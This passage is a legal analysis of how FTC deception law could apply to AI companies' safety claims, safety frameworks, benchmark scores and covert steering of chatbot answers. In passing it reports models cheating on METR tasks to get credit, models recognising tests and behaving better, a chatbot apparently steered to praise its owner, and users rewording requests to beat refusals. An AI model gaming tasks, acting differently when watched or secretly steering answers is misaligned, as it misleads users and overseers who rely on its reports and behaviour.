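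Companies may change their privacy policies, but they are still bound by their promises about data they already hold. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had collected customers' information under a promise not to rent it out, then rented it out anyway. It revised its policy only after the renting had begun, and the FTC objected to Gateway applying the new terms to information collected under the old ones.

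### A risk rating in a system card

Researchers and journalists read system cards closely, and some business customers use them when deciding whether to buy. A company would say that its card is meant to inform experts and is therefore not advertising. Under the California test, an audience of reporters and reviewers can be enough, because they pass the message on to buyers. Under *Bolger*, the card refers to a specific product and the company has an economic motive, but the card does not look like an advertisement. Whether a system card counts as advertising is an open question, though it looks more commercial if the company publishes it on launch day and links to it from the sales page.

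The rating is a judgement based on facts. The number of tests a company ran and their results can be checked, but whether those results amount to "low" risk is partly a matter of opinion. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It also says these tests do not show that the risk is high.

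A company's best defense is that it gave an honest opinion and explained the basis for it in the same document. This defense should usually succeed if the card describes the tests fairly, but it fails if the company left out a contrary result or described tests it had not run. It is also weaker if the marketing department repeats the rating outside the card. The FTC would judge the card by what its expert readers understand, but it would judge an advertisement saying "rated low risk" by what the public understands, and the public would not see the card's caveats.

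Whether a safety claim is material depends on the risk it describes. A business that plans to give an AI agent access to its files has good reason to care how often the agent deletes things without permission. The same business may not care about the model's rating for biological weapons risk, and the AI company could argue this.

### A pledge in a safety framework

A promise implies that the company intends to keep it, so a pledge the company never meant to honour is deceptive from the day it is published. If the company was sincere at first but later broke the pledge and left it on its website, it misled everyone who read it after the breach. The FTC lists failure to perform promised services as a deceptive practice, but its examples are promises to buyers, such as a mail-order firm's guarantee of prompt delivery. A company that openly withdraws a pledge before it has to act on it is in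 a much better position, because new customers can read the new terms. Earlier customers might complain that they relied on the old terms, especially if they paid in advance.

Anthropic has made the most prominent withdrawal of a safety promise so far. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

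On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to pause, and that it blamed stronger competition and weak regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

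Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still commits the company to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and it must match their precautions. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

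The argument for liability begins with the wording of the old pledge. A participant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had clearly presented the policy as unconditional. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic's own explanation could also be used against it. In February 2026 the company wrote that it had recognised, when it adopted the original policy, that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. It had hoped governments would help by the time those safeguards were needed. An FTC lawyer would ask why Anthropic told customers about the commitment but not about this doubt.

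Anthropic has a good answer to the charge that its promise was insincere. It had promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place, so it could expect them to be difficult and still mean the promise. It says that it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, and that in May 2025 it applied the stricter safeguards that the old policy required for more capable models. It had always said it would revise the policy, and it published the new version and its reasons. In a footnote to the 2024 and 2025 versions, Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. The footnote helps Anthropic but is not decisive, because the FTC generally does not accept that fine print can correct a misleading headline.

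Anthropic could also argue that the policy was not commercial speech, since it was meant partly as a model for other companies and for regulators. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require AI companies to publish such frameworks, so a company can now say it publishes one to obey the law, not to attract customers. But Anthropic wrote in the 2025 version that the policy also helped inform the public of its plans and commitments. The California Supreme Court accepted that many shoppers care about labour practices when they choose shoes, and some of Claude's customers may well have likewise chosen it because of Anthropic's reputation for caution.

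Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause probably did not deceive anyone by itself. The case for deception would be stronger if internal records showed that Anthropic had already decided not to pause while it still advertised the commitment, because customers who signed up during that time would have been misled. Customers who heard the old promise from a salesperson after February 2026 would also have been misled. Nobody has published evidence that either happened.

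Not every breach of a framework matters to consumers. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some standard techniques out of others. The delay technically broke its policy, but it probably would not have led any customer to cancel a subscription. Leaving out the techniques was more serious because it could have made a model look less capable of harm than it was.

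The newer policy has replaced the pledge to pause with several duties that are less drastic but much easier to check. Anthropic now promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees, which an investigator could check from the publication dates and a list of recipients. It also promises to commission an outside review of its compliance with its main procedures about once a year. If it describes a protection in a risk report, it will keep to that description or disclose the deviation.

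OpenAI also loosened its framework, though less abruptly. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, barred the release of models still rated above "medium" risk after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

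Like Anthropic's customers, a customer who relied on OpenAI's 2023 framework could complain that the company later added an exception. OpenAI's answer is that it published the exception before using it, so nobody who read the revised framework could have thought the limits were absolute. But the exception has conditions, and if OpenAI relaxed a safeguard without announcing it, it would break a specific and current promise. The FTC would find that breach easier to prove than any complaint about the rewriting.

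### A chief executive's essay warning of catastrophe

An essay such as Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for slower development is addressed to lawmakers and the public. Its forecasts cannot be proved false when they are published. Most of it concerns what governments and companies should do, and even the majority in the Nike case left that kind of speech fully protected.

A chief executive's warning that his company's models may soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity should not count as advertising. A critic could argue that it does, because readers may infer that the models are very good at ordinary work. The company would benefit from that impression, and Andrew Ferguson already suspects that such companies have commercial motives. But under *Bolger* an economic motive alone does not make speech commercial, and a distant danger is weak evidence of a subscription's quality.

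The company has less protection for individual facts in the essay. If the essay says that the company tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, that sentence describes the company's own operations, and company records can show whether it is true. The California Supreme Court held that Nike could not protect such statements by mixing them with opinions, because nothing forced Nike to combine them. A federal court might hesitate to apply that reasoning to an essay that hardly mentions a product. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company repeated the sentence on a sales page.

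### A signature on a voluntary accord

When six technology executives signed the White House accord in September 2026, their immediate audience was the President. But the accord mentions customers' confidence, which supports the argument that the signatures were also claims to consumers.

A company that signed a safety pledge with the government and took no steps to keep it would have made a misleading promise, and a bank choosing an AI supplier might have relied on that promise. The company would reply that a reasonable buyer would not expect exact compliance with a broadly worded pledge that has no legal force. It could add that an agreement with the government about public policy is not an offer to sell anything. If the case rested only on the signature, the company would probably have the better argument.

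Advertising the signature is different. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States. Joining was voluntary, but any company that claimed to take part had to be telling the truth. An AI company that falsely told customers it was honouring the accord would be in the same position.

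## Checking whether a safety or capability claim is true and supported

Once the FTC has established what a company told consumers, it can prove that the statement is false or show that the company had too little evidence for it. Lack of evidence is usually easier to show, because the FTC can demand the company's files. Suppose an AI company advertises that its model almost never helps anyone build a weapon, but has never measured how often it does. The company has broken Section 5 even if the claim later proves true.

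### The reasonable-basis rule

In its 1972 Pfizer decision, which concerned a remedy for minor burns and sunburn, the FTC set out the rule that a manufacturer should have a "reasonable basis" for its claims before it makes them. The FTC reasoned that buyers should not have to take an "economic gamble" to find out whether a product works, according to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021).

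In a 1984 policy statement, the FTC explained why missing evidence counts as deception. Anyone who makes an objective claim about a product also implies that they have good grounds for it. Consumers would trust the claim less if they knew there were none, so the implied message is material as well as false. The FTC decides how much evidence is enough by weighing six considerations, now known as the Pfizer factors:

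- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if the claim is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

The consequences of a false claim about an AI product can range from a bad meal, if a chatbot's recipes are worse than advertised, to a death, if it gives wrong drug doses. Cost is rarely a good excuse for not testing a claim, because a company can run thousands of automated test questions for far less than a drug company spends on a clinical trial. Some tests are expensive, however, such as testing whether a model helps untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Expert opinion is the hardest factor to apply, because researchers who test AI models have few settled standards. The FTC and the company would probably each bring experts who disagreed.

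Testing after an advertisement appears does not make up for a lack of evidence beforehand, but the FTC may consider later tests when it decides whether to sue, whether the original evidence was as weak as it looked, and how broad an order should be. If later tests prove that the claim was true, the FTC often considers a complaint inappropriate. For example, if a company advertised that its model resists manipulation after trying only 50 prompts, then got the same result with 5,000, the FTC might choose not to sue, though it still could.

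When the FTC alleges that a claim was false, rather than unsupported, evidence from any date is admissible. An incident in July could therefore help prove that a claim made in June was false, provided the model had not changed in between.

In its *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, the FTC tells everyone who takes part directly in marketing a product, or has authority to control that marketing, to check that its claims are adequately supported. By the same logic, a software firm that resells an AI model under its own brand should not repeat the developer's safety claims without checking the evidence for them. The FTC also does not automatically defer to a favourable finding by an industry's self-regulatory body, so a clean report from an auditor under the White House accord would be evidence in a company's favour but would not guarantee protection from FTC action.

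### When an advertisement refers to tests

A company that says "Our model refuses to help with weapons" is making an efficacy claim, because it promises a result without mentioning proof. The FTC judges such claims by the Pfizer factors. A company that says "Tests prove that our model refuses to help with weapons" is making an establishment claim, because it presents the result as scientifically established. The company then needs at least the evidence it advertised. If it names a particular kind of test, it must have run that kind of test. If it says only that something is "proven", it needs enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community.

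A company makes an establishment claim when it presents test results as convincing proof that its product works. It can describe a study without making this claim if it gives readers enough detail to judge the study themselves. A table of benchmark scores in a technical report may only describe the results, but a company that puts the same table on a sales page under the words "proven safe" is presenting the scores as proof.

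For health and safety claims, the FTC usually asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which it has defined in past orders as research that experts in the field generally accept as accurate. The phrase does not specify a particular test. It can mean a clinical trial for a claim about treating disease, but nobody has decided what it means for a claim that an AI model is unlikely to help a terrorist.

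### *POM Wonderful* and the limits on what the FTC can demand

The most useful court decision on these questions is *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (Srinivasan, 2015), from the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. POM had challenged an FTC ruling that it exaggerated the benefits of its pomegranate juice for heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. POM and its owners had spent more than $35 million on research, so the dispute was about how they had used the results.

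In one study, ten patients with narrowed arteries drank pomegranate juice for a year and nine did not. The drinkers' arterial walls became up to 30% thinner. Larger studies of 73 and 289 people then found no significant difference, but the juice's maker, POM Wonderful, kept advertising the 30% figure. In 2008 and 2009 it spent $1 million on a campaign that mentioned the small study but neither of the larger ones.

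POM treated its study of erectile dysfunction similarly. The researchers used a validated 15-question scale, on which the juice made no significant difference (p = 0.72; the usual threshold is 0.05). They also asked a single unvalidated question, on which the result was close to significant (p = 0.058). POM's press release named both measures but gave results only for the single question. AI companies face the same temptation when a model does well on one benchmark and badly on another.

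The court upheld the FTC's finding of deception. It accepted that heart and urology experts would require a randomised, controlled human trial before anyone claimed that POM's juice treats or prevents disease. POM's experts disagreed, but the court declined to choose between the two sides because substantial evidence supported the FTC's conclusion. An AI company that challenged an FTC ruling could face the same difficulty if the agency had credible experts on how to test a model, because judges would be reluctant to replace the agency's view with the company's.

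POM also argued that trials of a food are too expensive and impractical. The court answered that POM could have made a more modest claim and disclosed the limits of its research. But the disclosure would have needed to be clear. POM had called some of its studies "promising", "initial" or "preliminary", and the FTC found that these words did not change the overall impression and that "promising" even made it more favorable.

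The court rejected the part of the FTC's order that required POM to have at least two randomised trials before making any future claim about disease. The First Amendment allows the government to restrict commercial speech only if the restriction reasonably fits its purpose, and the court found no adequate reason for requiring two trials in every case. Even if a single large trial convinced every expert, the order would have stopped POM from telling consumers about it. The court let the FTC require one trial.

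For AI safety claims, the FTC can require the evidence that experts consider necessary, but it has to justify each further demand. It would probably lose if it ordered a company to prove beyond doubt that its model was harmless before saying anything favourable about the model's safety.

### The FTC's AI cases

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (May 2026) counts thirteen FTC cases over exaggerated AI claims since 2024. Seven of the latest eight concerned marketing to other businesses, which the FTC treats as consumers when they buy something. These cases are probably relevant to AI companies that sell to banks and hospitals.

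The companies discussed below all settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. None of them develops the kind of general-purpose model that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. But the cases show what the FTC looks for in a company's evidence.

DoNotPay advertised its subscription chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer" and an adequate substitute for a human lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had neither tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check its work. The lack of testing was enough for the FTC's case, so the agency did not need to count the chatbot's legal mistakes. It also alleged that DoNotPay falsely claimed it could find legal violations on a small business's website using only the owner's email address. Under the final order, approved in January 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to notify past subscribers. The order also bars the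 company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

Workado sold a tool that guesses whether a person or an AI model wrote a piece of text, and it claimed more than 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, although Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On non-academic text written by AI, it was right about 53% of the time, which Mufarrige, the consumer-protection director, compared to a coin toss. AI companies' tests therefore have to resemble what customers do with the product.

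Workado's order lasts 20 years. The company must have and keep evidence that is sufficient "in quantity, quality, and timeliness" for any claim about how well its detectors work, and it must describe that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. Timeliness would matter a good deal to AI companies, which update their models so often that a test from a few months earlier may describe a version that is no longer sold.

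The case closest to a dispute over AI safety concerned Evolv, whose scanners look for weapons at the entrances to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner at a school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity to detect more weapons, but this also increased the false alarm rate to 50%.

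AI models have a similar trade-off. A company can reduce the number of dangerous requests its chatbot answers by having it refuse more questions, including legitimate ones such as a nurse's question about overdoses. If the company advertises both a low failure rate and a helpfulness score, the two figures should come from the same version of the chatbot with the same settings.

Evolv had also advertised a favourable report from a sports-security centre as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), by the future chairman, summarises the allegation that Evolv had helped design the tests and remove negative findings from the report, and had sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. Evolv's settlement barred it from misrepresenting test results and let certain schools cancel their contracts. AI companies often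 cite outside evaluators too, and a company that pays for a test, chooses the tasks or edits the report should say so before it calls the result independent.

IntelliVision, which makes facial-recognition software, claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the software was not among the 100 best on one of the main measures of error in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, when it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. It promised that a photo or video "cannot" fool the system, and the FTC alleged that the company's testing could not support such an absolute statement. The final order forbids claims about accuracy, bias or how well the software resists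 being fooled unless the company has competent and reliable testing to support them.

IntelliVision had also advertised "zero gender or racial bias", although its error rates differed by sex and region of birth. Ferguson supported the charge over this claim in another *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), issued a week after the one on Evolv. He noted that people disagree about what bias means and declined to choose a definition. But he argued that because IntelliVision had not chosen one either, it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation of the phrase. Ferguson could make the same argument against an AI company that calls its model "safe" without explaining the word.

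The 2026 cases were less technical. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which together paid $930,000 over the "Active Listening" service. The firms had allegedly claimed, falsely, that the service eavesdropped on consumers and that consumers had consented to it. The FTC also settled with Air AI, which it had accused of misleading small businesses about how well its services performed, how much the businesses could expect to earn and their right to a refund. The settlement bans the company from marketing business opportunities.

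### Two scores that depend on the method

A single scoring decision can greatly change a measure of an AI model's capability. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, meaning it got credit for a task without doing it as intended. Counting those runs as failures gives the lowest figure, and counting them as successes gives the highest.

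An advertisement saying that GPT-5.6 Sol "can work on its own for 270 hours" would mislead readers. The figure is how long the tasks would take a person, and the model may finish them much faster. It is based on a 50% success rate, and most people would expect a worker they had hired to succeed more often. It also counts cheating as success, though a customer who asks for working software and gets software that merely passes the tests has not received what they paid for.

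Even the 11.3-hour figure needs a qualification, because METR did not consider its June figures robust. It had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. An advertiser could truthfully write: "METR estimated in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol completes about half of METR's test tasks that take skilled people 11 hours, counting cheating as failure. The estimate is very uncertain." The advertiser would be wise to add that other scoring methods gave much higher figures. It should not put the 270 hours in a headline and mention the cheating only in a footnote.

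The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 is about the software used to run the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, used the standard software it uses for every company's models. The model scored 99.9% with different software that included features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it works. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models.

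Both numbers are accurate, and a company that sells the tools along with the model can reasonably advertise what they achieve together. The 99.9% becomes misleading if the company prints it beside a rival's score from the standard software, because readers will assume that both models were tested under the same conditions. It could also mislead developers who use the model without those tools. An advertiser could truthfully say that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's context-management features and 62.7% on the standard setup.

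OpenAI claimed at launch that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the test has almost nothing left to measure. The claim is true of one test setup but not the other. The FTC would ask which setup a reasonable software developer would have in mind, and whether OpenAI's announcement made the difference clear. POM's press release also gave only the flattering result, but POM relied on the less trustworthy of its two measures, whereas both tests of Astra were sound and measured different things.

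### A hypothetical failure rate

Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot "fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests", where failing means giving help it should have refused. In the company's tests, the chatbot refused all 300 harmful requests.

Three hundred refusals in a row are far too little evidence for the advertised failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 correct refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is 0.0099, or just under 1 in 100. The test therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%, ten times the advertised rate. A chatbot that fails on 5 requests in 1,000 would still pass all 300 tests 22% of the time.

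To support the advertised rate, the company needs a number of tests *n* for which 0.999ⁿ is no more than 5%. That requires 2,995 tests without a single failure. As a rule of thumb, dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives the highest plausible rate. Each failure the company finds makes the job longer:

| Tests | Failures found | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
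| 300 | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4,750 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6,300 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 |

The company should set the number of tests in advance, because the calculation no longer holds if it keeps testing and stops when the results look good. The same problem arises if it tests ten kinds of harm and advertises only the one with no failures. POM's researchers gave a similar warning about a favourable result they found only by looking at subgroups after their trial ended.

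Even 3,000 tests without a failure would not prove the claim as most people would understand it, because the calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the harmful requests that real users make. If the company wrote 100 requests and reworded each one 30 times, it would have something much closer to 100 tests than 3,000. IntelliVision's millions of faces, generated from about 100,000 people, had the same weakness.

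Real users who want dangerous instructions can also try again after a refusal by rewording the request, splitting it into innocent-looking pieces or using a trick shared online. If each attempt succeeds 1 time in 1,000, and the attempts are independent, a person who makes about 700 has an even chance of succeeding at least once. A script can make that many attempts quickly, unless the company notices and blocks the account. The advertised rate could be true for each request and still give a poor idea of how hard the safeguards are to beat.

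The tests may also differ from how customers use the product. A company might test short conversations in English, while its customers have long ones in Hindi or connect the model to their email. Workado's detector shows how far accuracy can fall on material unlike what a model was trained on. Models can also sometimes recognise a test, and may then behave better than they would with a customer.

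Someone also has to decide whether each answer was a failure. Companies often use another AI model for this because reading thousands of answers is slow. If that model misses half the failures, the true failure rate is twice the measured one. The Legal 500's *NAD’s AI-washing Cases Remind Advertisers To Qualify Performance Claims* (2026) describes a related case from September 2026, in which the hearing aid manufacturer Starkey had used an AI tool to test its own AI product. The National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's self-regulator, saw potential in such testing but said that companies must validate it for the specific claim they want to make. For our hypothetical company, this could mean having people check a random sample of the AI model's decisions, including the answers it marked as safe.

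With good records, the company could advertise a narrower claim that is less attractive but that it could fully defend: "In tests in October, this version refused all 3,000 single requests for help with weapons, drawn at random from a larger set. We did not test repeated or disguised attempts."

### Whether any evidence supports a bare claim that a model is "safe"

A company that just calls its model "safe" may be able to argue that the word is puffery. If the FTC persuades a court that consumers take it as a factual claim, the company will need evidence, and it will be hard to say how much or what kind is enough. Under Ferguson's reasoning in the IntelliVision case, the company would have to support every reasonable meaning of the word. A parent might take "safe" to mean that the chatbot won't discuss suicide methods with a child. A bank might take it to mean that an AI agent won't move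 money without permission, and a newspaper reader might take it to mean that the model can't help someone start an epidemic.

There is a strong argument that no current test could support all of these claims. Tests can find failures, but they can't show that there are none, because people can type anything into a chatbot. Rare disasters are especially hard to test for. By the same arithmetic as before, a company would need about three million tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a million, and those tests would only cover requests that the testers had thought of. A company that says safety has been "proven" must also satisfy the relevant scientific community, and researchers disagree about how to measure the danger of the most capable models. AI companies often admit in their own reports that their tests can't rule out serious risks, and an FTC lawyer would quote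 those admissions.

One objection is that this standard would make the word "safe" unusable for almost any product. People call cars safe even though they can crash, and medicines safe even though they have side effects. A reasonable consumer understands "safe" to mean that the risks are low in ordinary use and that the maker has taken proper care. A company could support that claim for a defined use, such as homework help for teenagers, by combining realistic tests with records of what went wrong after release. The *POM Wonderful* decision also gives companies a constitutional argument, since the court worried about rules that keep truthful and useful information from consumers.

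The reply works for qualified claims, but it does little to support the word "safe" on its own. A car maker can point to crash tests that experts accept and decades of accident records. Makers of general-purpose AI models have neither, and their products are used for far more purposes. So a company today probably can't support an unqualified claim that a general-purpose model is safe, if a court decides that the claim is factual. It can support a claim that names the danger, the use and the test. The National Advertising Division takes a similar view of emerging science, saying that companies must carefully qualify claims based on it and disclose any significant limitations or inconsistencies in the evidence.

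Comparisons are easier to support than absolute claims. A company can run the same tests on its new model and its old one, and if the new one does better on nearly all of them, "our safest model yet" has a reasonable basis. The company should still make clear that it is comparing the model with its own earlier ones and not with its competitors', a distinction the regulator also drew in the Starkey case. It should also test for dangers that the old model was too weak to pose. A new model might refuse more harmful requests than the old one but give much more effective help with the few it answers.

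## The proposed policy on undisclosed steering of AI answers

The FTC's AI cases so far have concerned what companies said about their products. On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement that goes further. It says an AI company may be deceiving users if it deliberately makes a model pursue some aim other than the best answer and does not clearly tell them. The draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 7 July and was open for public comment until 31 July. The FTC had not made it final by early September, so a later version may now exist.

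Part of the draft applies ordinary deception law. A company that tells users one thing about its model and tells its engineers another could face a case without any new policy. The FTC's argument is weaker where it infers a single promise from the whole industry's marketing, and weakest where it claims that Section 5 overrides state law. Most safety training would probably be unaffected, as long as users can see when a model is withholding something.

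### Executive Order 14365

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, gave the FTC 90 days to write the policy and explain when the FTC Act's ban on deception preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and a later attempt to put the ban into a defence bill had also failed, as Moriarty (2026) recounts in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

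The order assumed that such preemption exists and left the FTC to find the argument for it. The Lawyers' Committee (2026), a civil-rights organisation, asked the agency to withdraw the draft, arguing that the draft came from partisan priorities rather than findings about consumers. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can direct the FTC's priorities, but courts give an agency's reading of the law more weight when it rests on careful study.

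The FTC missed the deadline by more than three months. It then asked for comments, which BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls a "curious step" for a policy statement. Ferguson said the comments would help the agency write a final policy that advanced Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, according to the FTC. But the draft would give the government more power over AI companies, and Moriarty finds that it contains an aggressive theory of deception and hardly any argument for preemption.

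### Whether AI companies promise the best answer

According to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC's argument begins with the claim that AI companies have "explicitly and implicitly" told consumers that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. The agency adds that people reasonably expect this of any tool sold for solving problems. As evidence that people trust AI systems, it cites one AI developer's finding that users accept answers without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time.

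This is thin evidence that the whole industry makes the same promise. Three groups that campaign on technology and free expression pointed out in a joint comment that the FTC cited no survey of what consumers believe, and that the draft's own footnotes quote quite different promises (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF, 2026). xAI sold its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic described Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". A customer who read both would expect the two chatbots to behave differently.

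Sayyed (2026) makes a similar point from case law in a comment published by the technology-policy think tank TechFreedom. Under *Kraft*, the FTC needs outside evidence of an implied claim, such as a survey, unless the claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. No single advertisement makes the industry-wide promise, which the FTC put together from several companies' marketing.

The 90% figure shows that people rely on the answers, but it provides little evidence of what they think the system is trying to do. Someone can follow a chatbot's recipe without checking it and still assume that the company has taught it to be polite and to avoid certain subjects. The evidence on the other side is not much better. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, cites a survey in which 91% of British adults thought that AI systems should treat people fairly, but that measures what people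 want, not what they expect from the product they use.

The Lawyers' Committee called it naive to assume that developers mainly want to give accurate answers. The committee may be right, but the FTC's theory depends on what companies lead people to believe. A company that cared more about keeping subscribers and secretly trained its chatbot to flatter them would depart even further from what it promised. The FTC considers motive irrelevant, so it could treat hidden flattery for profit the same way as hidden political steering. The flattery case would also be easier, since nobody would have to decide what counts as an ideology.

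The FTC could avoid relying on a promise shared across the industry by suing one company over its own words. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF describe one period when Grok kept mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and another when it praised xAI's owner, Elon Musk, unrealistically. They attribute both to steering by Musk or others at the company. If xAI's records showed that it had steered Grok on purpose, the FTC would have a better case based on the company's "truth-seeking" slogan than on anything it could infer from the industry as a whole.

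### Telling steering from error

The FTC defines steering as moving a system's answers towards objectives other than those users ask for or expect. Its main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices". National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) lists avoiding controversial topics and limiting the company's legal exposure as other possible motives. BCLP notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical.

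The draft does not treat hallucinations, the false statements that models make because of technical limits, as deceptive by themselves. This exception is sensible, but it does not cover advertising claims about accuracy like the one in the Workado case.

It is often difficult to tell steering from error. A language model first learns statistical patterns from a huge body of text. The developer then trains it further to make it useful as an assistant, often by having people compare answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF argue that human judgement enters at every stage, so there is no neutral version of a model for a company to depart from. The law firm ZwillGen makes the same criticism in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026).

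This objection would be decisive against a ban on shaping answers, but the FTC is not proposing one. It accepts that AI systems "simultaneously pursue multiple objectives" and that consumers will often expect this (Paubox, *FTC says secretly steering AI outputs may mislead users*, 2026). In a footnote, it concedes that the exact line of bias "may be difficult to draw", and it treats a system forced to put "a singular ideological objective over all else" as crossing that line. Hardly any commercial chatbot fits that description, so the FTC has condemned an extreme case and given little guidance about ordinary ones.

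If a chatbot understates how often a medical treatment fails, the cause may be an error, such as training text that contained few reports of failure. It may be steering, if the company told the chatbot to favour a sponsor's treatment. Or the people rating its answers may have preferred the reassuring ones, although nobody at the company wanted to mislead patients. The FTC has no test for this last case, which is probably common. The user would see the same wrong answer in all three cases, so an investigator would need the company's training records and its instructions to raters to tell them apart.

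Critics also dispute the assumption that removing bias makes a model less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center objects to it in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. The ACLU gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men were more aggressive in looking for jobs, not because they were better qualified. Correcting that bias would have helped an employer who wanted the best candidates. In other cases accuracy and equal treatment may conflict, and a company that advertises accuracy should then say which it has chosen.

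Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) predicts companies will complain that the FTC has not clearly defined "accuracy", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives". The law firm also warns that businesses that fine-tune another company's model, meaning that they train it further for their own customers, might be held responsible for steering they did not do and cannot detect.

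### Disclosure as a cure

A company can avoid liability by telling users that its system puts other aims ahead of theirs. The FTC wants a notice that will "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible". A clause in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single notice that the company later hides in fine print probably would not be either. The more the hidden aim would surprise users, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. This follows the FTC's usual approach to disclaimers, and Sayyed considers this part of the draft faithful to deception law.

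Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF object to the policy on First Amendment grounds. The government can generally require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", which might include the sources of a model's training data. The groups argue that the FTC instead wants companies to confess that they have put ideology above accuracy. Many companies would deny having done so.

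The FTC could reply that it forces nobody to publish anything, because a company can stop making the misleading claim. That reply works for an advertising slogan, but the FTC derives the promise partly from the nature of the product, so a company could not withdraw it by rewriting its advertisements. The company would have to retrain the model or publish the notice, so the First Amendment objection is a serious one.

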